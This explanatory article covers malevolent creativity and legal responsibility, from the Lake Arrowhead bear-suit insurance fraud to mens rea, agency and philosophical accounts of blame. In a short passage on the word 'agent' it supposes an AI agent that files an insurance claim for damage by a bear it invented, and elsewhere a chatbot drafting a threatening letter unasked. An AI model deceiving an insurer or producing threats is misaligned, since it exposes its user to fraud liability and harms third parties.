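# Legal responsibility for malevolent creativity, and who answers for harm generated by AI

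## What are malevolent creativity and legal responsibility?

Malevolent creativity means producing new and effective ideas or products in order to harm someone. A person or company that is legally responsible for a harm can be punished or made to pay for it. Psychologists study malevolent creativity and lawyers study legal responsibility, and the two subjects overlap when someone cheats or injures people in a way that lawmakers did not foresee. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request, has complicated matters because it can supply the plan or the words for such a harm, and sometimes carries out the act.

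A Californian insurance fraud contains most of the elements of malevolent creativity and legal responsibility. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Bear-suit attacks on luxury cars for insurance payouts lead to convictions* (2026), the claimants told an insurer that a bear had damaged the interior of their Rolls-Royce at Lake Arrowhead on 28 January 2024, and sent a video of it. The insurer found the claim suspicious, and state detectives who watched the video concluded that the bear was a person in a costume. A biologist from the state's wildlife department agreed. The detectives then found two more claims to other insurers, for damage to two Mercedes at the same place on the same date, and a search of the suspects' home found the bear suit.

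Three people pleaded no contest to felony insurance fraud, which allows a California court to convict without a trial or an admission of guilt. Each received 180 days in jail, to be served on weekends, and two years of probation. Two also had to repay money, one $55,360 and the other $52,268. A fourth defendant's case was still open when the department announced the sentences in April 2026.

### New, effective and meant to harm

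Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley (2008), in *Malevolent Creativity*, set out the concept in a study of terrorism and crime. They argued, against the traditional view that creativity benefits society, that the same principles govern creativity whether it helps or harms, and that only the intended purpose differs. On their account, a creative product must be new, and it must be effective in the sense that it must "satisfy the need for which it was created" (quoted in Pearson, 2020, *The Value of Malevolent Creativity*). The need is the maker's, so what the victims think of the product has no bearing on whether it was creative.

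Faking losses is an old kind of insurance fraud, but hardly anyone does it with a bear costume, so the Lake Arrowhead scheme passes as novel. Its effectiveness is more doubtful, because although the insurers lost $141,839 by the department's count, the scheme failed once someone examined the video closely.

Philosophers disagree about whether harmful acts can be creative, and whether creativity requires value. Berys Gaut, as Pearson reports, objected that if creativity required success, a terrorist plot would stop being creative once the police foiled it, although the creativity surely lay in thinking it up. Gaut instead asks whether a thing is good of its kind, so a plan need only be good as a plan. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply that everything belongs to many kinds, and that people would still call a new torture device creative if it killed too quickly to serve its purpose. They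 drop the requirement of value altogether. David Novitz denies that harmful acts are creative at all and prefers to call them ingenious destructiveness. Pearson thinks the value lies in the surprise that an original thing arouses in whoever calls it creative.

For legal purposes little hangs on this quarrel, because a botched fraud can be as criminal as a successful one. It is enough to read "effective" as fit for its purpose, whether or not the plan then succeeds. (Whether something can be creative with no thinking being behind it is a separate dispute.)

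Malevolent creativity is intended to cause harm, whereas negative creativity covers new and effective ideas that cause harm their author did not intend. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (2025) gives office examples. An employee who finds clever ways to skip work, leaving more for colleagues, shows negative creativity, while one who cleverly sabotages a colleague to win a promotion shows malevolent creativity. A film-maker who tried out a new bear costume in a borrowed Mercedes and accidentally ruined the leather would also have done harm through a new idea, but without malevolence.

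*The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity* cites an older definition of negative creativity that covered intent to gain an unfair advantage as well as intent to harm. Including advantage matters because most fraudsters want money and bear their victims no ill will. Ramos-Vera, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale in 7 Countries*, note that some later studies have broadened malevolent creativity to include self-interested conduct without deliberate harm, which loosens the 2008 definition. The bear-suit fraud fits the 2008 definition without that broadening. The fraudsters could get the insurers' money only by making the insurers lose it, so the loss was part of the plan even if nobody took pleasure in it.

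### How psychologists measure it

Researchers cannot ethically ask people to commit crimes, so most studies measure ideas. One method adapts a standard creativity test, in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object, and counts the harmful answers, such as using a brick as a weapon. Few people offer such answers unprompted, so *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry* (Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that asks for harmful ideas directly. Participants read about a provocation, such as a neighbour who promised to pay for help with a renovation and now denies it, and think of original ways to take revenge. Among the 105 students who first took the test, high scorers tended to be more fluent in ordinary creative tasks, more antagonistic in personality, and angrier before the test began.

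The other common measure is a questionnaire, the Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale, with 13 questions about how often a person hurts others, lies or plays tricks. Ramos-Vera and colleagues gave it to 2,937 people in seven countries and found that it worked much the same way in each. They also noticed that only two of the 13 questions refer to anything new or original. A high score may therefore show that someone is unpleasant without showing that they are creative.

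If inventive harm is a speciality of criminals, they should score higher than other people on both measures. Perchtold-Stefan, Szabó and colleagues, in *Criminal Genius or Everyday Villain*, tested this on 368 men in Romania: 140 inmates of a maximum-security prison, 122 police officers who worked in or around it, and 106 men from the general population. All of them filled in the questionnaire. They then read six provocations and had three minutes to write down one idea for revenge for each. Four raters judged how harmful and how original the ideas were, and a man's score was the number of his harmful ideas that were at least moderately original. About 23% of the men produced no harmful ideas, either refusing or proposing something peaceful, such as talking to the wrongdoer. The researchers left these men out of the scoring.

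| Group | Questionnaire, average (maximum 52) | Revenge test, average (maximum 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 9.20 | 0.95 |
| Police officers | 4.74 | 1.46 |
| General population | 7.19 | 1.06 |

The prisoners reported the most malevolent behaviour, though their lead over the general population was just short of statistically significant. The police had the best ideas on the test, but their advantage was slight and was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for age and education. Perhaps officers learn tricks by watching inmates. A prison sample also leaves out criminals inventive enough to avoid prison, which is a serious gap if the question is about criminal genius. Still, nothing here suggests that the ability to think of new harms is unique to criminals.

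Past conduct is a poor guide to test scores in other groups too. Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg (2026) studied 248 American undergraduates in *Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity*. Their full model, which included past behaviour and narcissism, explained about 9% of the variation in overall scores.

### From the idea to the deed

Some researchers distinguish having harmful ideas from carrying them out. *Malevolent Creativity and Malevolent Innovation* reserves "malevolent innovation" for ideas that someone puts into practice, and in its subtitle describes the link between malevolent creativity and malevolent innovation as tenuous.

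*Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* reports two data sets in which people who had just invented acts of revenge answered whether they would carry them out in real life. In one, 18.7% of 107 participants said yes, and in the other, 7.1% of 79 did. In the larger group, those who said no had scored higher on the test, on average, than those who said yes. The question was hypothetical and a yes or no is a crude measure, but the results count against treating a talent for nasty ideas as a sign of danger. In a further sample of 160, participants thought they would be most likely to act if the wrongdoer had hurt their friends or family.

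The same paper gives the bear-suit fraud as an example of wrongdoing that entertains the public. In its pilot study, 21 people rated ordinary acts of aggression and inventive versions of the same acts. They found the inventive versions funnier, thought their short-term consequences less severe, and were more willing to endorse them. The sample is too small to offer more than a hint, though the news coverage of the bear makes the result plausible.

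### The parts of legal responsibility

No legal system has an offence called malevolent creativity. In *Creativity and Crime*, Cropley and Cropley define "creative crime" as the use of effective novelty to achieve ends that a statute forbids, and they complain that neither creativity research nor law enforcement has adequate terms for it. They contrast it with the case of a Canadian teenager who took a television from a parked truck and sold it for $20 because he wanted to see a film. In law, though, existing offences cover both what the teenager did and what the people behind the bear suit did. Courts deal with inventive harm through offences such as fraud, theft, criminal damage, assault or murder, none of which requires novelty. Novelty may still affect the sentence, since rules in both California and England allow a judge to treat planning and sophistication as grounds for a heavier one.

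A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes, and the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A civil wrong, or tort, is a wrong against a particular person or company, who can sue for compensation and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. One act can be both a crime and a tort. The district attorney prosecuted the bear-suit claimants for fraud, and the insurers could also have sued them for deceit. The orders to repay combine features of criminal and civil law, because a criminal court made the offenders compensate their victims.

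Every crime requires an act, or a failure to act by someone with a duty to do so. A harmful idea alone is not enough, but people can be guilty of a crime well before any harm occurs if they agree to commit one or start to attempt it. The Lake Arrowhead case involved two kinds of act, damaging the cars and submitting the claims. Damaging one's own car is normally lawful, but in California the intent to defraud an insurer makes it a crime if the car is insured.

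Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many American states have drawn on, distinguishes four levels of it. The table shows how they apply to someone in a bear suit who climbs into a stranger's car and rips the seats.

| Level | What the code requires | The person in the suit |
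|---|---|---|
| Purpose (intention) | A conscious aim to bring about the result | Wants to ruin the seats |
| Knowledge | Awareness that the result is practically certain | Wants only a good video, but knows the claws will tear the leather |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Realises the claws may well tear it, and climbs in anyway |
| Negligence | Failure to notice such a risk, when a reasonable person would have | Never gives the claws a thought |

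California has not adopted the code, and English judges have developed their own versions of these ideas. For instance, an English jury may infer intention when the defendant knew that the harm was virtually certain. But the levels of fault are much the same everywhere, and serious offences usually require one of the higher levels. One of the Californian offences in the bear case requires wilful damage with intent to defraud. The other requires that the person presenting a claim know it is false. A relative who filed the papers honestly believing that a bear had been in the car would have committed neither offence, however gullible the relative was.

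Some offences, and all claims for compensation, also require causation. The usual test is that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act, and that the two are connected closely enough for it to be fair to hold the defendant responsible. Causation is easy to show for the torn seats. It is less clear for the insurers' money, because the California Department of Insurance gives $141,839 as their total loss, whereas AP's *California bear suit luxury car scam ends in insurance fraud sentences* (2026) gives nearly $142,000 as the amount the claimants sought, and a claim that an insurer refuses causes no payout. Whether the insurers paid does not affect the crime of presenting a false claim, which is complete once somebody knowingly presents it, but it matters a great deal for repayment. The repayment orders against two of the defendants suggest that the insurers paid at least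 some of the money.

Strict liability is the exception to these requirements about a person's state of mind. Liability is a legal duty to bear a consequence, such as punishment or damages, and it is strict when it does not depend on fault. For example, a driver who breaks the speed limit because of a faulty speedometer is normally still guilty. In civil law, the old example is a wild animal. If a real bear had escaped from a private zoo and wrecked the Rolls-Royce, its keeper would generally have to pay, however good the locks were. Accountability is a wider notion and closer to blame. It means being open to a demand to answer for what one did. The keeper with good locks could fairly say that there was nothing to answer for, but would still have to pay.

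Most schemes involve several people, and the law can connect each of them to the harm. Complicity makes a person responsible for a crime they helped or encouraged someone else to commit, so lending the costume while knowing the plan could be enough. The gullible relative is what lawyers call an innocent agent, someone who carries out a crime for another without being guilty, and a court would treat whoever deceived the relative as having filed the claim. If a company had filed it, the court would also have to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's own, which is called attribution. Under these rules, each part of the harm in the bear case leads back to a human being who meant it. By contrast, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems fitting but nobody meets the conditions for it.

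### Three meanings of "agent"

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act for reasons, such as the person who put on the bear suit to get money from an insurer. In law, an agent is a person authorised to act for another, called the principal. An insurance agent, for example, sells policies for an insurance company. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Software can be called an AI agent whether or not it acts for reasons, and the name does not make it anyone's authorised representative.

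People arguing about AI often switch between these meanings of "agent" without noticing. Suppose a car owner tells an AI agent to get as much as possible out of the insurer, and the software files a claim for damage by a bear it made up. One person reasons that agents act for reasons of their own, so the software committed the fraud and the owner is not liable. Another reasons that a principal answers for what an agent does within its authority, so the owner is liable. They reach opposite results because each relies on a different meaning of the word. The owner may well be liable, but a court would have to base that finding on what the owner did, knew and ought to have foreseen. The rules on principals and legal agents presuppose that both sides have consented to the relationship, and people disagree about whether software can consent to anything.

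## Can something be creative if no agent made it?

The usual tests of a creative product are novelty and effectiveness, which don't depend on who or what produced it. Several philosophers also require that an agent, meaning something that acts for reasons, made it on purpose. If they are right, software that does not act for reasons cannot be creative, and a harmful plan it produces cannot be malevolent creativity, however new and effective the plan is.

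Gaut imagines someone accidentally knocking over a set of paints in a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. Gaut denies that either the picture or the person was creative, because nobody intended the result. But as Helliwell points out in *Can AI create with flair*, Gaut excludes only works that come about by pure luck, so a painter who makes skilful use of drips and splashes can still be creative.

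The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) lists things that no agent made, such as an intricate snowflake, a sunset with stunning layers of colour and a new pattern of dunes in a desert. It also describes a snowboarder who, without knowing it, makes a pattern of tracks that looks pleasing from high above. The snowboarder is an agent but did not mean to make the pattern, so it is not creative under the agency condition, which requires that an agent made the thing intentionally. Under the same condition, someone who admires an arrangement of stones on a beach and then learns that the waves put them there may go on admiring it but has to stop calling it creative. Only a handful of philosophers have explicitly endorsed the agency condition, and psychologists mostly leave it out.

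### The argument from praise

In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes offer a reason for these intuitions. They argue that to call something creative is to praise it, and that praise makes sense only if someone is responsible for the thing. "That sunset is creative" strikes them as nonsense. They think anyone who said that Picasso's *Guernica* was creative but that no one was responsible for it would have misunderstood the word "creative". They also think no one can consistently call the special theory of relativity creative and deny Einstein the credit.

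Paul and Stokes also argue from how people defend calling something creative. An admirer explaining why a Jackson Pollock painting is creative will probably describe how he danced across a canvas on the floor and threw paint from sticks and trowels. This suggests that people care how a thing came about, but it is weaker evidence that creativity requires agency, since a geologist can describe in just as much detail how a glacier carved a valley. In another argument, Paul and Stokes imagine a world whose inhabitants produce tools and artworks purely by instinct, as easily as people breathe, and conclude that it would contain no creativity. Readers who do not already accept that creativity requires agency may well disagree. The two philosophers grant that none of their arguments is conclusive by itself.

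Blame seems to need someone responsible, just as praise does. People who call a fraud malevolently creative are usually condemning the fraudster as well as describing the fraud, and they could hardly condemn anyone if they thought nobody was responsible. Suppose the paint in Gaut's studio lands on a finished portrait and happens to turn it into a cruel and very funny caricature that the sitter never lives down. This would be malevolent creativity if a jealous rival had painted the caricature, but here nobody set out to hurt the sitter.

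The parallel is imperfect because people blame each other for unintended harm if they should have taken more care, but they don't praise someone for producing a masterpiece through clumsiness. The visitor to the studio may therefore owe the sitter an apology and the painter substantial compensation. But the visitor would be blamed for carelessness, and the blame would be much the same if the paint had left an ordinary blot.

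### Evolution as a counterexample

Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, reject the agency condition. They argue that evolution can be creative even though it has no purposes and deserves neither praise nor blame. Their main example is the remarkable variety of horns and frills on the skulls of horned dinosaurs, the group that includes *Triceratops*.

Currie and Turner build on the work of Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining old ideas, exploring the possibilities within a set of rules, and changing the rules. They find counterparts for all three in biology. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, and a horse and a donkey produce a mule. Natural selection moves a population step by step through possible forms towards ones that suit its surroundings. Occasionally, a change such as the arrival of many-celled organisms makes whole new ranges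 of forms possible. Evolution also differs from spilled paint because selection keeps some mutations and discards others, even where the mutations are random.

They reply to the argument from praise that purpose and understanding are how people are creative, and that other processes may be creative in other ways. They borrow this reasoning from Gaut himself, who says that people often create by using their imagination, although creativity does not require it. They suggest that unconvinced readers can recognise two kinds of creativity, one intentional and one not, and admit that the choice between one concept and two is partly a matter of taste. A defender of the agency condition who accepted the second kind would disagree with them about little more than the use of the word "creativity".

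Currie and Turner also sketch a more radical view, on which a process is creative if its products reward aesthetic attention. They acknowledge the worry that people can give such attention to practically anything, so nearly every process would count. The view also doesn't fit harmful creativity well, since a new way of emptying pension accounts may be highly effective without rewarding aesthetic attention.

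One of Currie and Turner's examples involves harm. After people introduced cane toads to Australia, the toads spread rapidly, and those at the front became more active and fed faster than those in areas already invaded. This behaviour was new and worked well for the toads, but native animals that ate them died of the poison. If Currie and Turner are right, the change may even have been creative, but nobody would call it malevolent. The only people anyone could blame are those who brought the toads, and they just wanted to protect sugar cane from beetles.

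### Neither intended nor accidental

Generative AI is a harder case for the agency condition than evolution, because it produces poems, pictures and plans, which people normally make on purpose. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, compares it with older software. A traditional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, so any novelty in the output belongs to the programmer. Developers train current systems instead. A network of simple processing units starts with random connections, and an automatic procedure adjusts them over thousands or millions of trials until the network reliably recognises, say, pictures of goats. With further training, a network can produce new pictures of goats by following a rule that no one gave it and that people may never know.

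Langland-Hassan cites a 2023 comparison on the Torrance tests, a widely used measure of creative thinking, as evidence that such systems are creative. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, took the tests eight times, and its best attempt matched or beat the highest-scoring of 24 undergraduates for fluency, flexibility and originality. Using the best of eight attempts favors the model, but the result still makes it hard to deny that some of its answers were new and apt. It cannot show whether an agent produced them.

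*Creativity in the Age of AI* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Langland-Hassan compares training a network to tuning a guitar. If the strings are tuned to a chord, anyone who strums them will produce harmony, and not by accident. He argues that training similarly adjusts a network so that what happens inside it is "very far from an accident", even if nobody intended the result. He thinks human artists are often in a similar position. Experience and genes have tuned the songwriter Neil Young, and songs can come out of him that he did not plan.

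The spilled paint was both unintended and a fluke, so we cannot tell from Gaut's example which of the two prevents the picture from being creative. A trained network's output may be unintended without being a fluke. But that is not enough to make it creative. A snowflake's symmetry is not a fluke, because physics makes water freeze into six-sided crystals, but it is not creative either.

Harmful output can also fall between the intended and the accidental. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot an innocent question about collecting an overdue bill, and it drafts a new and very persuasive kind of threatening letter. Nobody intended the letter, since the customer did not ask for threats and the developers did not plan any. But if the training data contained many threats, the chatbot may well write something similar again, so it would be misleading to call the letter an accident.

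### Ability instead of agency

Pearson and colleagues agree with Langland-Hassan that there is a middle ground, but they find the idea of tuning too vague. A machine that painted one fine picture and then broke down might just have been lucky, and one that painted the same picture for ever would soon stop being creative. They propose that a system is creative if it has a creative *ability*. It must have produced at least one new and valuable thing, and be organised so that it can do so again, neither randomly nor repetitively.

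On this account, intention is evidence of creativity, not a requirement for it. Someone who says what they will make, then makes it and explains how, has probably not just been lucky. Other evidence can also suffice, such as repeated success, a design suited to its purpose, or the ability to work around obstacles. Even a single work can be enough. Emily Brontë finished only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but she planned it carefully and solved many smaller problems in writing it, so she could almost certainly have written another good one.

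This is the most convincing of the objections, because it explains why intention seems so important without requiring it. But it would also count many other things as creative. Oysters, for example, repeatedly make valuable new pearls, yet Gaut lists an oyster making a pearl among the things that are not creative. Pearson and colleagues may accept this result, since they are willing to call natural processes creative, but their readers may not.

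A defender of the agency condition might point out that people write generative AI software, choose its training data and type the requests. Pearson and colleagues answer that none of these people can accurately foresee the output. An earlier version of their paper compares the person typing to Napoleon, who asked the painter Jacques-Louis David to show him calm on a fiery horse but gets no credit for the painting's creativity.

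They also argue from ordinary usage, since Paul and Stokes rely on what it sounds natural to say. They compared the phrases "AI creates", "scientist creates" and "painter creates" in Google's database of books published from 1900 to 2022, and found that "AI creates" rose steeply from about 2017. They also searched a large collection of online news, and conclude that English speakers increasingly describe AI as creative. They call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and recommend further research, including studies of other languages.

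This evidence may be too weak to call even suggestive. Writers also say that AI creates jobs, risks or confusion, which doesn't credit it with creativity, and the phrase would become more common anyway as people wrote more about AI. Some writers may also believe, wrongly, that AI has intentions, in which case they are still applying the agency condition. Pearson and colleagues consider this possibility and find the research divided. They can point to philosophers who call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has conscious intentions, but philosophers aren't a representative sample of ordinary speakers. First impressions don't settle the question either. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Stokes and Paul accept that most people probably take AI-made pictures for expressions of creativity at first, but they still keep the agency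 condition.

If creativity needs no agent, calling something creative cannot always be a way of praising it. Pearson and colleagues suggest that "creative" expresses a more general approval, which usually takes the form of praise when it is directed at a person. When it is directed at software, it is approval "without any attribution of desert", much as one might approve of a good oven. Presumably people can also disapprove of software without supposing that it deserves anything, as they might disapprove of an oven that burns the bread.

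The abstract of the paper's first version kept the agency condition for specific contexts, and its introduction mentioned love letters and eulogies, where sincerity matters. The condition also seems worth keeping for "malevolent creativity", since the phrase accuses someone of ill will.

### The torture device

People generally approve of creativity, but Pearson and colleagues mention one important exception, its dark side. The usual example is a new instrument of torture, which bears on the argument from praise as well as on whether creative things must have value. If "creative" is always praise, a creative thing must be good in some way. Someone who thinks an instrument of torture can be creative without being good in any way must reject the first step in the argument for the agency condition, that the word is always praise.

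Novitz refuses to call such an instrument creative because he thinks creating and destroying are opposites. Livingston, in *Explicating ‘creativity’*, replies that this argument relies on two meanings of "destructive". Perhaps nobody can create and destroy the same thing in the same sense at the same time, but a sadist who builds a new machine and hurts people with it destroys neither the machine nor the people.

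Livingston requires only that a creative act be an effective means to some end, good or bad. Complete failures do not qualify, but partial ones can. Some early aircraft crashed because the pilot could not steer them properly, but their design produced enough lift to leave the ground, and that part of the design was creative. Hills and Bird's torture device, which kills too quickly, is a difficult case for this view and for Gaut's, because it fails to do the one thing its inventor intended. Hills and Bird add that creative people have many worthless ideas, such as Nikola Tesla's plan for a thought camera. Pearson thinks this gets the order wrong, since people judge what someone has made before they call that person creative, and the label does not then apply to everything the person thinks of.

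In 2020 Pearson held that the value lies in surprise, but he also required agency. He wrote that a cowpat that happened to resemble the *Mona Lisa* would astonish people, but they would not call it a creative product because they would not believe anyone had made it on purpose. By 2026 he and his co-authors had dropped the agency requirement. On their new account the cowpat still isn't creative, but only because nobody could rely on the cow to produce another like it.

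The torture device example weakens the argument from praise but does not refute the agency condition. Under Livingston's definition, calling something creative is not a compliment, but it still refers to someone's intentional use of a means. One can therefore consistently hold that a torture device can be creative, that calling it creative need not express praise, and that only agents create.

### Harm without ill will

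The critics make a good case that something that is not an agent can produce new and effective things. None of them infers that a non-agent deserves blame for what it produces. Currie and Turner explicitly say that evolution does not, and Pearson and colleagues distinguish approving of something from judging what it deserves. So a harmful output may be creative even if no agent made it, but its creativity is no reason to blame the system that produced it, because novelty is not one of the conditions for blame.

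"Malevolent" implies ill will, even if "creative" does not require an agent. The chatbot's threatening letter could be new, effective and frightening, but it would be malevolent only if someone, or conceivably something, intended the harm. Showing that software is creative would not settle whether it can intend anything. "Negative creativity" does not quite fit the letter either, because it presupposes an author, and the letter may have none.

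The malice behind a harmful act can also come from a different source than the creativity. Napoleon did not have to be creative to get the picture he wanted. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a new way to cheat pensioners and uses the answer is acting malevolently, even if the idea owes nothing to their own ingenuity.

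## Why can accidents and natural processes not be held accountable?

Nobody would blame the paint that spilled in Gaut's studio, or hold a cane toad accountable for its poison. When newspapers report that a storm was responsible for several deaths, they mean only that the storm caused them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates this causal responsibility from moral responsibility with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If that person had no reason to expect the explosion, they still caused it but may not deserve blame.

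Accountability therefore takes more than causing harm, and philosophers disagree about what else it takes. Their best-known answers all exclude storms, viruses and falling rocks, but for different reasons. The reasons matter because people may hold someone accountable to condemn what the person did, deter others, hear an explanation or get the damage repaired, and these purposes do not all fail in the same way when the cause is a natural event.

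### Ill will

Strawson's argument in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) starts from how much people care about each other's attitudes towards them. If someone treads on another person's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt or malice, but the victim will not resent it in the same way. On this account, blame is a reaction to the ill will or indifference that an injury reveals, and it rests on a demand that people show each other some regard. A rock that lands on the same hand shows neither ill will nor indifference, because a rock cannot care about anyone, and indifference in this sense is a failure to care by someone who could have.

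Condemning a rock is pointless because it has no attitude to condemn. For the same reason, a rock can't apologize or be forgiven. Strawson describes asking for forgiveness as partly admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and partly giving up that attitude, and forgiving as accepting this.

Strawson also noticed that people plead for leniency in two ways. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" are excuses. They show that this injury did not reflect a bad attitude, and they leave the person as open to blame as anyone else for whatever he does next. "He's only a child" is an exemption, which suspends the usual demand that a person show regard for others. People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards an exempt person, and see someone to manage, treat, train or avoid. He thought one can fight such a person but not quarrel with them. Everybody takes this attitude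 to a virus, which doctors fight but nobody blames.

Herodotus says that after a storm wrecked the Persian king Xerxes' bridges over the Hellespont, he had his men give the strait 300 lashes. If a community's habits of blame determine who or what is responsible, as some readers take Strawson to imply, it is hard to say what Xerxes got wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this objection, and it also discusses several philosophers who suggest an answer by arguing that resentment contains a thought that can be true or false. In Gideon Rosen's version, part of that thought is that the offender "showed an objectionable pattern of concern". A strait cannot show concern of any kind, so Xerxes' anger rested on a mistake, even if every Persian had shared that anger.

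### The capacity to obey

Prison harms a person much more than resentment does, so the power to punish needs its own justification. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, Hart considered why legal systems generally do not punish people who were unconscious, mistaken about the facts, under serious threats or suffering from certain mental illnesses. He rejected the explanation that punishment always requires moral guilt. Many laws forbid things that are not wrong in themselves, such as competing with a state monopoly of rail transport, and he saw no injustice in punishing someone who had voluntarily broken such a law.

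Jeremy Bentham's earlier answer was that punishment works by threat, so it is useless against small children, people too ill for a threat to influence, and anyone who did not know what they were doing. His theory also fits natural processes, since no penalty would reduce the number of hurricanes. But Hart found a gap in the theory when applied to people. Even if a threat could not have influenced a sleepwalker, punishing sleepwalkers might deter others, such as people who would otherwise risk faking a blackout. Someone who cared only about deterrence might therefore want to punish sleepwalkers. Hart concluded that excuses protect the individual against the rest of society and are worth having even if they make the law's threats less effective.

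Hart suggested thinking of criminal law as a "choosing system", in which people can find out roughly what penalty an act carries and then decide whether to do it, much as they decide whether to make a will or sign a contract. Courts set aside wills and contracts that result from mistake or coercion because these do not express a real choice, and Hart thought criminal excuses had a similar basis. Without excuses, a person could be jailed for any collision with someone else. Nobody could plan around that, because people know very little about the chances that their body will accidentally bump into another person's.

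Nayfeld, in *Criminal Responsibility*, summarizes Hart's rule as allowing punishment only of people who broke the law, have certain capacities and had a fair opportunity to obey. He argues that the rule rests on liberty and justice, not usefulness. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, objects that David Brink's theory of culpability, which develops Hart's idea, cannot explain why it matters whether wrongdoers knew they were doing wrong. This dispute is about people who can follow rules, which excludes storms because they cannot learn of a rule or decide to follow it.

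We don't punish sleepwalkers or storms, but for different reasons. Jailing a sleepwalker would be unfair to him. When Xerxes had the Hellespont whipped after a storm destroyed his bridges, the punishment was pointless rather than unfair, because a body of water cannot be wronged.

### Responding to reasons

If a rock is not responsible because the laws of physics fixed its path, then people may not be responsible either, since for all anyone knows those laws fix human behaviour as well. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, thinks that people's status as responsible agents should not depend on whether physicists find that the laws of nature make events 99% or 100% probable. With Mark Ravizza, he developed a theory based on a kind of control that people could have in either case.

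Fischer imagines turning his car to the right when, unknown to him, the steering is broken so that the car would have gone right whatever he did. He could not have made it go left, but he steered it to the right for his own reasons and in the normal way. He calls this guidance control. He would not have had this control if a sneeze or seizure had jerked the wheel, even if the car had followed the same path.

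Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the conditions precisely. An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if it comes from the agent's own "mechanism", and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. (A mechanism here is just the way an action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation.) Being moderately responsive involves two abilities:

- **Receptivity.** Across a range of possible situations, the agent would recognise good reasons to act differently, in a pattern that makes sense. Some of these must be moral reasons. Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50, and would see that $5 million was too much but not that $6 million was, fails this test.
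- **Reactivity.** In at least one possible situation, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it.

A falling rock cannot be held accountable because it would fall the same way if a child were underneath. A virus is a slightly harder case because its evolution can look like a clever response to an obstacle. When most people become immune to one variant, another that evades their immunity may take over because more of its copies survive. Nothing in this process can recognise immunity as a reason to change or a patient's suffering as a reason to stop.

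It makes no sense to demand an answer from a natural process, because it does not act for reasons. A meteorologist can explain what caused a storm to turn north, but the storm had no reason for turning.

Todd and Tognazzini's example suggests that Fischer and Ravizza's conditions are too easy to satisfy. In it, a man called Tony recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except, inexplicably, for one person's, and he slaps that person to amuse a friend. Tony seems to meet both conditions, but he could not have recognised the reason against this slap, and Todd and Tognazzini think it would be unfair to blame him. One remedy they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against the act. This would excuse some people who meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, and it would still exclude rocks and viruses.

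A storm cannot repair a house or pay for the work, but insurers, governments and neighbours can repair damage that was not their fault. Legal systems often rely on the fact that compensation, unlike condemnation, requires someone who can pay rather than someone who did wrong.

### A gust, a sleepwalker and a driver

Suppose a man waiting for a night bus falls and breaks his wrist. In one version, a gust of wind knocks him down. In another, a sleepwalker walks into him. In the last, a driver reaching for a dropped sandwich drifts towards the kerb and clips him with a wing mirror.

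The *Model Penal Code* defines an act as a bodily movement, and a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation, so a prosecutor has nobody to charge for the gust. The man has nobody to sue either, unless someone else contributed to the accident. Blame does not even seem fitting here, so there is no responsibility gap.

The code requires criminal liability to rest on a voluntary act, or on failing to do something the person was physically able to do. A sleepwalker's movements do not count as voluntary, and neither do reflexes, convulsions, movements while unconscious, or conduct under hypnosis. The Attorney-General's Department's *4.2 Voluntariness* explains that Australia's federal code similarly requires conduct to be "a product of the will". This requirement rarely decides a trial. The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §702-200* notes that in most cases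 the defendant will obviously have acted voluntarily.

English law reaches a similar result through the defence of automatism. According to *Criminal Liability* (2013), a summary by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, the defence is available for every crime and covers people who totally lacked control of their bodies through no fault of their own. The standard example is a driver who swerves into a pedestrian because a swarm of bees has got into the car. This example comes from *Hill v Baxter* (1958), which an MP recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Automatism as a Legal Defence Debate* (2019), but it was hypothetical. The actual driver in that case lost after claiming that he had blacked out.

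English courts treat loss of control as automatism if its cause was external, such as a blow to the head, and as insanity if the cause was internal. A sleepwalker may therefore be treated as legally insane. In *R v Burgess* (1991), the Court of Appeal applied the insanity rules to a man who had attacked a friend while apparently asleep. According to *A Practical Guide to Insane and Non-Insane Automatism in Criminal Law* (Nagesh, 2021), the court said that a danger of recurrence was an added reason to call a condition a disease of the mind, but that its absence did not rule this out.

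The classification affects both the burden of proof and the outcome. Once a defendant has produced enough evidence of automatism, the prosecution must disprove it or the defendant goes free. A defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it, and if he succeeds in the Crown Court he receives a special verdict of "not guilty by reason of insanity". The judge may then discharge him, order supervision or send him to hospital. The Law Commission points out that a diabetic who loses control after taking insulin as prescribed is entitled to an acquittal, but the law treats one who loses control after blamelessly missing a dose as insane. The Commission's *The defence of insanity* calls the case law incoherent and says that a new project on reform will start when resources allow.

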